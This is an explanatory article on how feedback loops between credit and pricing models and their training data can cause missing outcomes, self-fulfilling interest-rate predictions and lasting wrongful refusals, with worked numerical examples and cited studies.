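# Feedback loops in algorithmic pricing and lending

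## What is a feedback loop between a model and its training data?

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's decisions affect the data used to train that model or its successor. Banks, shops, insurers and online platforms use statistical models to make predictions from past records, and they act on those predictions. They also periodically retrain the models on data that include records made since the models went into use. When an organisation does both, part of the new model's training data is a by-product of the old model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes a loop in which each deployed predictor shapes the data for the next, and adds that the statistical uncertainty of one round carries over into later rounds. A mistake in the first model can therefore persist after that model is replaced, and it may shrink or grow.

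The idea is older than machine learning. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) traces related ideas back almost a century, to work on economic forecasts that change what they forecast.

### One loan and one price

Suppose someone applies for a £5,000 loan. The applicant's income, debts and payment history are the features, or facts the lender records about the case. The model uses them to predict an 88% chance of repayment. The lender's cutoff is 85%, so it grants the loan. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes the same sequence of features, prediction and threshold, and argues that the basic difficulty is that nobody knows the outcome when the decision must be made. Two years later, the lender records "repaid" or "defaulted" beside the features, and that row joins the training data the next time the model is retrained.

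Now suppose the prediction had been 80%, and the lender refuses the loan. The applicant's features stay on file, but the outcome column stays empty, so a model that needs outcomes to train on cannot use the row. The lender's decision therefore determines whether the next data set includes an outcome for that applicant.

A posted price works a little differently. A shop's model predicts that 40% of visitors will buy a jacket at £60 and 25% at £80. Expected revenue per visitor is £24 at £60 and £20 at £80, so the shop posts £60. Every visitor then produces an outcome, a sale or no sale, so no rows are missing from the data. But the shop's decision sets the price in every row, so the data only show responses to £60, and a wrong prediction about £80 can go uncorrected.

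### Five places where a decision can come back

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted the loops they found by which part of the chain the decision feeds back into. In their scheme, "ML model" refers to the model's training or validation data.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
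| Sampling | Who applies | After many refusals, people from one district stop applying |
| Individual | The person | A loan pays for a van, and the borrower earns more and can repay more easily |
| Feature | The recorded features | Repayment raises the borrower's credit score and default lowers it |
| ML model | The training data | Only granted loans add a repayment outcome |
| Outcome | The outcome itself | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

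The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. A borrower who opens several credit lines to look better on paper changes their recorded features but not their ability to repay. Pagan and colleagues call such a loop adversarial because the person affected by the decision reacts strategically. They concede that papers on the subject often don't clearly distinguish individual loops from feature loops.

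Retraining alone does not make a loop. If a lender could obtain every applicant's repayment record regardless of its decisions, the data set would not depend on them, and there would be no ML model loop. Likewise, a high interest rate that causes a default closes an outcome loop only if someone uses that default in later training or validation. Several loops can also run at once. For example, a single refusal can keep a row out of the training data, discourage the applicant's neighbours from applying and leave the applicant poorer.

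A loop is also different from a bias that was in the data from the start. If a lender's first training set came from city branches and held few rural borrowers, the first model would misjudge rural applicants before the lender had used it to make any decisions, and would go on misjudging them if the lender never retrained it. A loop can then act on that bias. In the classification, sampling loops and ML model loops affect how well the data represent the population. Feature and outcome loops affect how well the records measure what they stand for. Individual loops change the people themselves, so that accurate data come to reflect earlier unfair treatment. Loops also differ from outside changes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) distinguishes shifts in the data caused by a model's use from shifts that would have happened anyway. A rise in defaults caused by a recession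 is of the second kind.

Pagan and colleagues' simulations of a recommender system show that a feedback loop can create a bias or remove one. In one run, the platform began with 496 users from one group and 504 from another that was, on average, less interested in the item on offer. Users who got no recommendation left, and the platform replaced them with users drawn from the two groups in proportion to its current membership. After 10,000 steps, the second group had fallen to 89 of 1,000 users. In another run, the platform's records initially understated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the loop kept adding accurate observations until the understatement disappeared. These are toy systems with chosen rules, so the results show that both outcomes are possible but give little evidence of how often they occur.

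### Missing outcomes and changed outcomes

One of the two main mechanisms in lending is selective labels, where the decision-maker sees outcomes only for approved cases, such as repayment on granted loans. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates this with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. The missing outcomes distort testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is meant to improve on. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that accepted credit applicants are the ones who looked safest, so a scoring model tested on them alone will look better than it is.

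A performative effect is a change in people's behaviour or outcomes caused by the model's own decisions. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something by being spoken, as "I apologise" does. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the term into machine learning. Its opening example is a costly loan that raises the risk of default. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) find two such effects in lending: the interest rate changes who defaults, and customers change their payment patterns to suit the model. They consider the second harder to fix, because a lender can at least account for the first by making its predictions conditional on the interest rate.

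Performative effects can make a prediction more likely to come true (self-fulfilling) or less likely (self-negating). For example, a hospital's prediction that a patient will return within weeks is self-negating if it leads the hospital to arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well.

Selective labels hide an outcome, performative effects change one, and either can occur without the other. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, combine them in a cycle in which the lender publishes a model, the population responds, and the lender scores the applicants and then sees repayment only for those above the threshold. They prove that retraining on accepted cases alone can produce a model as far from the right one as the permitted range allows, even when nobody's behaviour changes.

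The harm from a missing outcome depends on why it is missing. Outcomes are missing at random if whether the lender saw them depends only on recorded features. The term is misleading, because a strict cutoff on those features qualifies even though it involves no chance. Outcomes are missing not at random if their absence also depends on the outcome through unrecorded factors. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who overrule the model because an applicant has a County Court Judgment (an English court's ruling that someone owes money), which is not among the model's features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same concern about judges, who may know things about a case that are not in the data.

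Suppose 100 applicants have identical recorded features, and 80 of them would repay. If the lender uses no further information to choose among them, about 80% of its loans will be repaid, and its records will accurately reflect the whole group. Now suppose 20 of the 100 have a court judgment against them that the data doesn't record, and only 10 of those 20 would repay. A loan officer refuses all 20. Of the 80 who get loans, 70 repay, which is 87.5%. The next model will assign 87.5% to everyone with those features, including people with judgments, and its training data will contain no evidence that this is too high for them. Kozodoi and colleagues note that in practice it is difficult for a lender to tell which of the two situations it is in, because the information needed to distinguish them was not recorded.

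### Greedy decisions and exploratory ones

The lender with the 85% cutoff follows a greedy policy, a rule that always makes the decision that looks best on current estimates. In pricing, this is usually called certainty-equivalent pricing, because the seller sets the price as if its estimates were certain. The alternative is exploration, which means making some decisions partly to learn from the results, even though this may cost money now. A lender explores if it grants loans to a random 5% of applicants below the cutoff.

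A propensity is the probability with which a policy takes a given decision in a given case. Under the greedy policy, the propensity of a loan is 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it. The lottery raises it to a known 0.05 below the cutoff, so an analyst can correct for the thin sample by counting each of those loans as 20. Weighting cannot help when the propensity is zero, because there are no loans to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that standard corrections assume every case has a non-zero chance of being observed. This is rarely reasonable with selective labels, because the people whom decision-makers find easiest to turn down never enter the data. A greedy lender with perfect records can therefore satisfy the missing-at-random condition and still have no direct evidence about the people it refuses.

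More exploration yields more information but makes a system's output worse. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes, for example, that adding more random noise to a live system's predictions measures feedback more precisely but makes the published predictions worse.

### Loop gain

Loop gain, or g, is the share of an error that returns after one full turn of the loop. Suppose a model overstates a group's default risk by 10 percentage points. The lender charges the group more, some extra borrowers default because of it, and the next model, trained on those defaults, overstates the risk by 5 points. Then g is 0.5, and if nothing else changes, the error shrinks to 2.5, then 1.25, and so on toward zero. With a g of 1.2, the same error grows to 12, then 14.4, then about 17.3. A self-negating loop has a negative g, so the error changes sign with each turn. At −0.5 it shrinks from 10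 to −5 to 2.5, and at −1.2 it grows from 10 to −12 to 14.4.

The gain depends on how much the data change when the model changes, and how much the fitted model changes when the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the model's loss function (its measure of error), retraining settles down if the product of these two amounts is less than one. The more the fitted model responds to the data, the less the data can respond to the model before this guarantee no longer applies.

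So far the error has been a single event. Often something pushes in the same direction every round, for instance a credit file that always omits rent payments. Call the push s. The error after each round is then s plus g times the previous error, and it comes to rest where e = s + g·e, which gives

e = s / (1 − g)

when g lies between 0 and 1. With a push of 2 points and a g of 0.5, the error climbs through 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 towards 4. With a g of 0.9 it climbs towards 20. At a g of 1 or more there is no resting point to climb to.

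Hardt's analysis has the same form, with predictions in place of errors. Each new model equals a stable signal, independent of the model, plus a coefficient times the previous model. Hardt's example is a video platform that gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time. If a video's quality alone would produce 10 minutes of watch time and the coefficient is 0.5, predictions settle at 20 minutes, and they are correct because prominence adds the other 10. Predictions can thus pass every accuracy check even when they are far from what would have happened without the model.

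Hardt also shows that a strong loop need not grow without limit. A penalty on large predictions during training divides the gain, so a suitable penalty can reduce it from 1.2 to 0.6. This preserves the ranking of cases but makes the predicted values wrong. The ranking may be enough for ordering videos, but a lender that sets interest rates from predicted default probabilities also needs the values to be right.

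The result assumes that no kind of case disappears from the data. Selective labels violate this assumption in lending. If a lender never lends to certain applicants, any error in the model about them stays the same after each retraining, which amounts to a gain of exactly 1.

### Two questions for the evidence

A loop exists if g differs from zero. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) point out in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* that today's and tomorrow's predictions are almost always strongly correlated, even without a loop, so watching the model's output can't show whether one exists. They instead propose adding a little random noise to today's predictions and checking whether tomorrow's predictions follow it. In the simplest case, the slope of the relationship between the noise and tomorrow's predictions is the loop gain.

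In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a more drastic test for one part of the loop, the effect of predictions on outcomes. They suggest assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. By their formula, smaller effects take many more cases to detect. If one prediction leads to 10% defaults and the other to 20%, the test needs at least about 98 cases per group at the usual 5% significance level. If the default rates are 10% and 11%, it needs at least about 7,200 per group.

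The other question is whether the loop amplifies. In Hardt's model, the gain, g, can be estimated from two successive retrainings: if predictions moved by 4 points the first time and 2 the second, g is 0.5. This works only if outside conditions stay the same, so a recession between the two retrainings would invalidate the estimate. The term "positive" can also cause confusion. Engineers use it for any loop that reinforces its input, but Pagan and colleagues complain that other fields use it to mean desirable. A loop with a g of 0.5 is positive in the engineers' sense, but a single error in it dies out, while a constant bias ends up doubled. A study can therefore establish that g is above zero without establishing whether it is 0.1, which increases a constant bias by a ninth, or 0.9, which multiplies it by ten.

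## How can a lender that sees only the loans it grants go on refusing good borrowers?

When a lender wrongly refuses a loan, it never learns that the applicant would have repaid, so retraining has nothing to correct. If it wrongly grants one, the default enters the training data and the next model gives similar applicants a lower chance of repaying. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) calls wrong refusals self-fulfilling and wrong approvals self-correcting. The paper measures the damage as regret, the reward a lender misses compared with one that knows each applicant's true chance of repaying. Regret from a wrong refusal keeps growing as long as similar people apply.

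### Twenty unlucky loans

Suppose a lender earns 18 on each repaid loan and loses 100 on each default. It breaks even when 18p = 100(1 − p), where p is the share of loans repaid. To avoid a loss, it needs p to be at least 100/118, or 84.7%. The lender follows a greedy policy and keeps a separate estimate of p for each applicant segment, such as self-employed drivers.

One segment has a true repayment rate of 90%, so loans to it earn 6.2 each on average. The lender doesn't know this and tries 20 loans. If three borrowers default, the observed repayment rate is 85%, just high enough for the lender to continue. If four default, the rate is 80%, and the lender stops. Two defaults would be typical, but there is about a 13% chance of four or more. After four defaults, the lender's estimate stays at 80%, because it makes no more loans to the segment and every later retraining uses the same 20 records.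 If another 1,000 people from the segment apply, the lender turns away about 900 who would have repaid and loses about 6,200 in potential profit, neither of which appears in its accounts.

A segment with a true repayment rate of 80% loses the lender 5.6 per loan. It has a 41% chance of three or fewer defaults in the first 20 loans, so it often looks good at first. But the lender then keeps lending to it and collecting repayment records. After 200 loans, there is at most about a 4% chance that the segment still appears above break-even.

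| True repayment rate | Average profit per loan | Chance that the first 20 loans look unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.2 | 13% |
| 86% | 1.5 | 30% |
| 80% | −5.6 | 59% |

If 100 segments repay 90% of their loans and another 100 repay 80%, the lender would on average wrongly refuse 13 of the good segments and wrongly accept 41 of the bad ones after the first trial. After a few hundred more loans, it would have dropped nearly all of those 41, so almost all its remaining mistakes would be wrong refusals. It would still be refusing the 13 good segments, along with a few more that passed the first trial but later had a bad run. If the lender checks again after 40 loans, for example, the number of good segments refused rises from 13 to about 17.

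With 100 loans in the trial instead of 20, the chance that the 90% segment looks unprofitable falls to about 4%. Good borrowers are therefore most likely to be wrongly refused if they belong to a small segment, where the lender has few records, or to one whose true repayment rate is only a little above break-even. The lender loses less by refusing the second group, but those applicants are still denied loans.

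### When a model can judge people the lender has never funded

The example assumes that the lender learns nothing about one segment from loans to another. Most credit models, however, do share information between segments. The usual choice is logistic regression, which assumes that each one-unit increase in a feature multiplies the odds of repayment (the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting) by a fixed amount.

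Suppose applicants whose debts are 10% of their income repay at odds of 24 to 1, or 96%, and those at 20% repay at odds of 12 to 1, or 92.3%. An old rule made the lender refuse everyone above 20%. A logistic regression trained on the granted loans will estimate that the odds halve with every 10 percentage points of debt relative to income, so it will predict odds of 6 to 1, or 85.7%, for applicants at 30%. That is above break-even, so the lender starts granting them loans. If the odds do keep halving, the prediction is right, and the lender has corrected its mistake without any data on the people it used to refuse.

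In *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021) give the general conditions under which a logistic regression fitted to financed clients has about the same coefficients as one fitted to all applicants. Outcomes must be missing at random, there must be enough data, and the model must be correctly specified, meaning that its formula can express the true relationship between features and repayment. They simulated 10,000 applicants and hid the outcomes of everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was below 30%. The model fitted to the rest was very close to the model fitted to everyone. In an earlier paper, *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (2019), the same team notes that estimates from financed clients are still less precise, since they come from fewer records.

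In the lock-in example, outcomes were also missing at random and a separate average for each segment could express any pattern, but the lender didn't have enough data. It had 20 records for the segment, would never get more, and had no formula connecting the segment to others. A lender can rely on its records only when granted loans cover the whole range of features in large numbers. Otherwise, it has to rely on its formula being right where it has never been checked.

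Suppose the formula is wrong. The odds halve between 10% and 20% as before, but applicants at 40% repay 90% of the time, perhaps because many of them are homeowners with secure jobs. The logistic regression still predicts odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, so the lender refuses them. The lender can't detect the error from its records because the model fits the granted loans perfectly. Now suppose the model is too optimistic instead, and applicants at 30% repay only 70% of the time rather than the predicted 85.7%. The lender grants these loans, sees the defaults and corrects the model. Extrapolation can err in either direction, but the errors that lead to refusals last because the lender never sees whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

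The type of model matters as well. A decision tree splits the training data into groups and predicts each group's average. As Kozodoi and colleagues point out, tree-based models can't extrapolate beyond the feature values found among accepted applicants. In the example, a tree would put an applicant at 40% in the same group as those at 20% and predict 92.3%. Two lenders with identical records could therefore treat the same person in opposite ways, one refusing because a line slopes down and the other lending because a step is flat. (In practice a separate rule, such as a cap on debt, may block the loan anyway.)

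Valdrighi and colleagues use an extreme case of misspecification to prove their result about retraining on accepted cases. In their example, everybody repays, and a single feature equals −1 for 90% of people and +1 for the other 10%. The lender multiplies the feature by a weight, which can't be negative, and approves scores of zero or more. With any positive weight, it approves only the 10%, all of whom repay, so retraining pushes the weight up to its maximum and the other 90% stay refused. If the lender had seen everyone's outcomes, the weight would have fallen to zero and it would have approved them all. The example depends on a model with no constant term, which can't represent everybody repaying. It proves that exclusion can be that severe, but a competent lender wouldn't use such a model.

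Gaps in coverage are easy to find in practice. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lending platform that required a credit score of at least 660. All 53,367 loans it issued were among the 186,644 applications with a recorded score of 660 or more, so none of the other 204,000 applications produced a repayment record. Any prediction for those applicants is an extrapolation, however large the data set. Ehrhardt and colleagues mention unemployed people as another group that lenders never finance.

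Repeated retraining doesn't necessarily fill the gaps in a lender's data. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained its model over 500 batches of applicants, adding the newly accepted applicants to its data each time. For one feature, none of the accepted applicants had a value between −3 and 1, although the most common values among all applicants were in that range.

Ordinary tests can miss the problem too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* describes an experiment with records from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff learn the outcomes only of calls they investigate. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained on investigated calls did badly on calls that staff would confidently have set aside, and testing it only on investigated calls didn't reveal this. With the real data, the model mostly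 agreed with staff about those calls. So extrapolation doesn't always fail, but a lender that tests only on granted loans can't tell whether it has.

### When staff use information that the data leave out

So far the lender's decisions have depended only on recorded features. When a loan officer overrides the model because of unrecorded information, the next model can be too optimistic. In the earlier example, an officer refused 20 of 100 applicants over unrecorded court judgments, and the next model predicted 87.5% repayment for a group whose true rate was 80%.

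Suppose the lender now dismisses the officer and lets the model decide. It expects a profit of 325 on 100 new applicants but loses 560, because 80 repay and 20 default. These defaults pull the estimated repayment rate below 84.7%, so the lender stops lending to anyone with those features, including the four in five who have no court judgment and would be profitable to lend to. Because the lender has given up the information it needed to tell good applicants from bad ones, correcting its over-optimistic estimate leads it to refuse both.

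Overrides in the applicant's favour can have a similar effect. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that an operator may finance an applicant whose score was too low, after seeing proof that the client is good. Suppose 100 applicants score below the cutoff and 70 of them would repay. An operator funds the ten with the best documents, and nine of them repay. If the next model is trained on those ten loans, it will predict a 90% repayment rate for all low scorers.

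We should therefore expect a model trained only on granted loans to be too optimistic about refused applicants when staff are good at their jobs and use facts missing from the data. Raw default rates can't prove this, because they also reflect differences in recorded features, which a model can take into account. Such differences explain part of the gap in Kozodoi and colleagues' Spanish data, where borrowers defaulted on 39% of accepted loans and 66% of loans approved at random.

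How common such overrides are probably depends on how automated the lender is. In their 2019 paper, Ehrhardt's team considers missing not at random the most plausible case in credit scoring, because customer advisers can act on relevant facts outside the data. The 2021 paper finds missing at random realistic if the lender decides only by a score and a cutoff and has kept every feature that went into the score.

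A lender that assumes nothing about the people it refused can still work out a range for the whole group's repayment rate. Of the 100 applicants in the example, 70 repaid, 10 defaulted and 20 are unknown, so the rate must be between 70% and 90%. Break-even lies inside that range, so the lender can't tell from its records whether lending to the whole group would be profitable. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, which analyzes algorithmic decisions, likewise obtains exact answers only where outcomes are missing at random and every kind of case has some chance of selection.

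With real data, the range of possible default rates can be too wide to be useful. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants for consumer credit, 169 of whom defaulted. The default rate among all applicants would be 1.7% if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and 61% if all of them would have. The paper treats the refused applicants' outcomes as missing not at random because the bank declined those it judged most likely to default. That isn't enough to justify the assumption, since the bank may have judged them only on recorded features. But the paper is right that a lender in this position can't learn from its data how large a correction it needs.

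### Comparing lenient and strict loan officers

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues first formalised selective labels in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). They wanted to know whether a model could make better decisions than people who may have this kind of unrecorded information. Their method, contraction, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others.

In lending, suppose two loan officers receive similar mixes of applicants. The lenient one grants 90 loans out of 100 and the strict one grants 80. An analyst takes the lenient officer's 90 loans, removes the ten that the model rates riskiest, and compares the default rate of the remaining 80 with that of the strict officer's 80. If the model's 80 have fewer defaults, the model's selection was better than the strict officer's at the same approval rate. Both groups contain only granted loans with known outcomes, so the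 analyst doesn't have to guess how refused applicants would have behaved.

However, the method tests the model only as a way of refusing more people. It gives no information about the ten applicants whom even the lenient officer turned down. A lender could use it to show that its model beats its staff and still not know whether both are refusing the same good borrowers.

A lender that watches only its model's accuracy may not notice the problem either. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, found that accuracy fell only slightly when loan models were trained under survival bias, meaning only on cases that had passed an earlier selection.

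### When bias against a group makes the model favour it

Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on a prejudiced loan officer's decisions can favor the group the officer was prejudiced against, which they call bias reversal. Their result requires selective labels (repayment is recorded only for loans that were granted), a decision-maker who holds one group to a different standard, and facts that the decision-maker can see but the data don't include.

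Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 300 applicants whose recorded features are the same. An officer who interviews them can tell that in each group 100 are strong and will repay 96% of the time, 100 are middling and will repay 90% of the time, and 100 are weak and will repay 60% of the time. If everyone got a loan, the repayment rate would be 82% in both groups. The officer lends to strong and middling applicants from A but, out of prejudice, only to strong ones from B. Borrowers from A then repay 93% of their loans and borrowers from B repay 96%. A model trained on these loans, with group membership as a feature, will rate applicants from B as safer, because a stricter standard raises the repayment rate among those who meet it.

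The result depends on what the model is trained to predict. Rambachan and Roth consider two alternatives, predicting the officer's decision and counting every refused applicant as a failure, and both reproduce the officer's bias. In the example, the predictions are as follows.

| What the model predicts | Training data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Granted loans only | 93% | 96% |
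| The officer's approval | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Approval followed by repayment | All applicants | 62% | 32% |

The last row matters because labeling refused applicants as defaulters can seem prudent. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes a milder version, which treats the experts' decision as the outcome only in the kinds of cases where they nearly always agree. This is sensible if their agreement reflects knowledge. But if loan officers consistently refuse a group out of shared prejudice, the method would label those applicants as defaulters in the training data. The paper leaves that situation to future work.

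The model can also favour a group and still misjudge it. In the first row, both predictions are well above the true 82%, and group B's is further off. The reversal may also be temporary. If the lender replaces the officer with this model and lends to everyone, repayment in both groups will fall towards 82% and the difference between them will disappear. Rambachan and Roth analyse a single round of training, so their theorem doesn't cover repeated turns of a loop.

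Their evidence comes from records of police searches of pedestrians in New York from 2008 to 2013. They created training sets with different degrees of bias by treating some searches as if they had never happened. As the simulated searches became more biased against African Americans, the model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the two alternative models placed more. This confirms the theory in realistic data, but the bias was simulated and no loans were involved.

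Lending departs from the theory in at least two ways. The theory assumes that the decision-maker accepts at least some people from every group with every combination of recorded features. If an officer refuses everyone in group B, the data include no successful borrowers from that group to make its other applicants look more creditworthy, and the lender must again extrapolate. The theory's main version also includes group membership as a feature. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) explain in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that American rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race, religion or sex, with an important exception for mortgages. Rambachan and Roth show that without this feature the reversal still occurs if the other features fully reveal each person's group. If they reveal it only in part, the gap between the groups can move in either direction.

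After a history of prejudice, a model can err in either direction. If loan officers held a group to a stricter standard but still lent to some of its members, a model trained on repayment may well overestimate that group's creditworthiness. If they lent to no one in the group, or if the lender trains its model on past approvals, the old refusals are likely to continue.

### How thin credit files spread a refusal

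An applicant turned down by one lender can try another, whose records may be better. In the example with 20 trial loans, if three lenders each tested the 90% segment independently, all three would wrongly reject it only about 0.2% of the time. Competition would protect most good borrowers if the lenders' mistakes were independent.

Credit files can make one lender's decisions depend on another's. A credit bureau collects repayment records from many lenders and supplies them to others assessing applicants. Someone who gets a loan and repays it builds up a history that any of these lenders can use, but someone who is refused does not. The refusal therefore leaves the first lender with no repayment outcome to train its model on, and every other lender with less information about the applicant. People with little or no credit history have what the industry calls a thin file.

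Suppose a lender wrongly refuses a young worker's first loan application. The two years of payments the worker would have made never reach the credit bureau. A second and a third lender each require at least a year of credit history, so they refuse too. Neither has misjudged the worker's segment, but the first lender's mistake causes all three refusals. If every good borrower in the segment were in this position, the chance of being wrongly refused by all three would rise from 0.2% to the first lender's 13%. That is an upper limit based on invented numbers, and how close a real market comes to it depends on how many lenders require a credit history.

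A thin file is also weak evidence of risk. *Enhancing credit scoring accuracy with a comprehensive evaluation of alternative data* analyses 356,255 customers with home loans, 30% of whom had no record at the credit bureau. Of those without a record, 6.78% defaulted, compared with 7.05% of those with one. But all of these customers got loans, and lenders may have approved those without records because of other information, so refused applicants with thin files could be riskier.

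Other kinds of data can fill part of the gap. Kumar and colleagues note that in 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission acknowledged that alternative credit scores might help people who have no credit history but pay their rent on time or own a car. A single lender can also start to reverse the process by granting a small loan, because a year of repayments gives every other lender that uses the bureau a record to assess.

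## Can a refusal or an interest rate bring about the default it was based on?

A lender that expects defaults charges a higher interest rate, which can itself cause some of them. A refused loan can't default, but the refusal can push the applicant towards default on another debt. Both effects are performative, unlike the missing outcomes in the previous section. Several studies have found that higher rates increase defaults, though their estimates vary widely, and there is less evidence on refusals.

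### Cost, selection and later access

The simplest way a high interest rate can cause a default is by raising the repayments. Repaying £5,000 over two years takes about £231 a month at 10% interest and £280 at 30%, so a borrower with £250 a month to spare can afford the loan at 10% but not at 30%. A higher rate also weakens the incentive to repay, which economists call moral hazard.

A higher interest rate can also raise the default rate through selection, by changing who accepts the loan. Suppose 80 of 100 approved applicants are safe, with a 5% chance of default, and 20 are risky, with a 30% chance. At a low interest rate, they all borrow and 10% default. At a higher one, half the safe applicants find a cheaper lender, while the risky ones stay because no one else will lend to them. Of the 60 who remain, 8 default on average, or 13.3%. The lender therefore records a higher default rate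 at the higher interest rate, even though no applicant's own risk has changed.

A lender that wants to undo the effect needs to know what caused it. Cutting the rate for existing borrowers reduces defaults caused by the cost of the loan, but not those that arise because the high rate drove safer applicants away. To reduce those, the lender would have to advertise a lower rate and win the safer applicants back.

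The remaining channel is later access to credit. Suppose someone who owes £3,000 on a card at 35% applies for a loan at 12% to pay it off, and the lender refuses. The applicant keeps paying about £690 a year more in interest than they would have on the loan, and eventually defaults on the card. If the lender then checks the credit bureau to see whether refused applicants defaulted, the refusal will look justified. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder version, in which a refused applicant tries other lenders and the resulting credit checks lower the applicant's score.

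### A prediction that comes true

Suppose a lender sets its interest rate 2 percentage points above its predicted default rate, and the true default rate is 5% plus half the interest rate. The lender starts with a prediction of 5% and retrains its model on the results.

| Retrainings so far | Predicted default | Interest rate | Actual default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 7% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 8.5% | 10.5% | 10.25% |
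| 2 | 10.25% | 12.25% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 13.1% | 11.6% |
| Many | 12% | 14% | 12% |

The model's prediction of a 12% default rate is accurate, so comparing predictions with outcomes would not reveal a problem. But 7 of those 12 percentage points come from the interest rate. If the lender had charged everyone 2%, only 6% would have defaulted.

The loop gain here is 0.5, so each retraining halves the distance to the resting point of 12%. The distance starts at 7 points and drops below 0.1 points after seven retrainings. If the lender waits two years for outcomes each time, that takes 14 years. The economy will probably change before then and move the resting point, so a real lender may spend most of its time away from it.

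If default instead responds more than one for one, rising by 1.2 points for each point of interest, the predictions run 5%, 13.4%, 23.5%, 35.6%, 50.1% and upwards, and the formula has no stable rate at which they could stop. But a default rate can't exceed 100%, and with that limit at least one prediction must come true, provided outcomes respond to predictions without sudden jumps. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains why, using an argument from the 1950s by the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. In a square with the prediction along the bottom and the outcome up the side, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where outcome and prediction are equal. In this example, they are equal when everybody is predicted to default. The lender would stop lending long before that, and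 its estimate would then stop changing because it would see no new outcomes.

Lenders often create jumps by sorting borrowers into price tiers. Suppose a group gets the standard rate if its predicted default rate is below 10%, and a higher rate otherwise. Suppose also that 8% of its members default at the standard rate and 14% at the higher one. A lender that starts with a prediction of 9% will settle at 8%, and one that starts with 11% will settle at 14%. Two identical groups could therefore be charged different rates indefinitely because of a small difference in the first model, even though the predictions for both had become accurate.

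If the jump goes the other way, so that a higher prediction lowers the default rate, there is no stable prediction. Suppose the lender assigns a budgeting adviser to any group with a predicted default rate above 10%, and the adviser cuts defaults from 12% to 6%. The prediction will then alternate between 12% and 6% as the model is retrained. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

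### Where retraining settles, and whether that is a good place

The framework of Perdomo and colleagues rests on what they call a distribution map, written D(θ). For each possible model, with parameters θ, it gives the population of features and outcomes that would result from using that model. In the lender's example, the map takes a prediction p to a population in which 6% + 0.5p of borrowers default. The map is fixed, so using the same model twice produces the same population twice. Retraining then means choosing

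θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(current)).

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower average loss on the population that resulted. A lender can check stability with the data it has, but not optimality, because those data don't show how people would have responded to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data such a model produces never contradict it.

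A stable model can have a much higher loss than the best possible model. If the lender measures loss by squared error, the stable model in the example has an average loss of 0.106, while a model that predicted no defaults would have a loss of 0.06. Using the second model, the lender would charge 2% interest and 6% of borrowers would default. The prediction would be 6 percentage points too low, but the loss would be lower because half as many borrowers would default.

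Here the optimal model is also better for borrowers, but it need not be. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin represents repayment, and 70% of one group and 30% of another would repay if the model predicted 50% for everybody. If repayment responds moderately to the prediction, the stable model correctly predicts 75% and 25%. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, and 77% and 23% actually repay. Its predictions are too extreme, but they push repayment rates closer to 100% and 0%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. The weaker group repays less often than under the stable model.

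Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting the population as it is, from steering, or changing the population to make it easier to fit. Either can produce a low prediction error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises the same concern about accuracy. It describes predictors that shape outcomes and still make predictions that no feasible computation can tell apart from what happens, and asks whether such predictors are worth having.

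Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the population can change for a given change in the model.
- Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point changes.
- Strong convexity, γ, is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and so how firmly the data hold the model in place.

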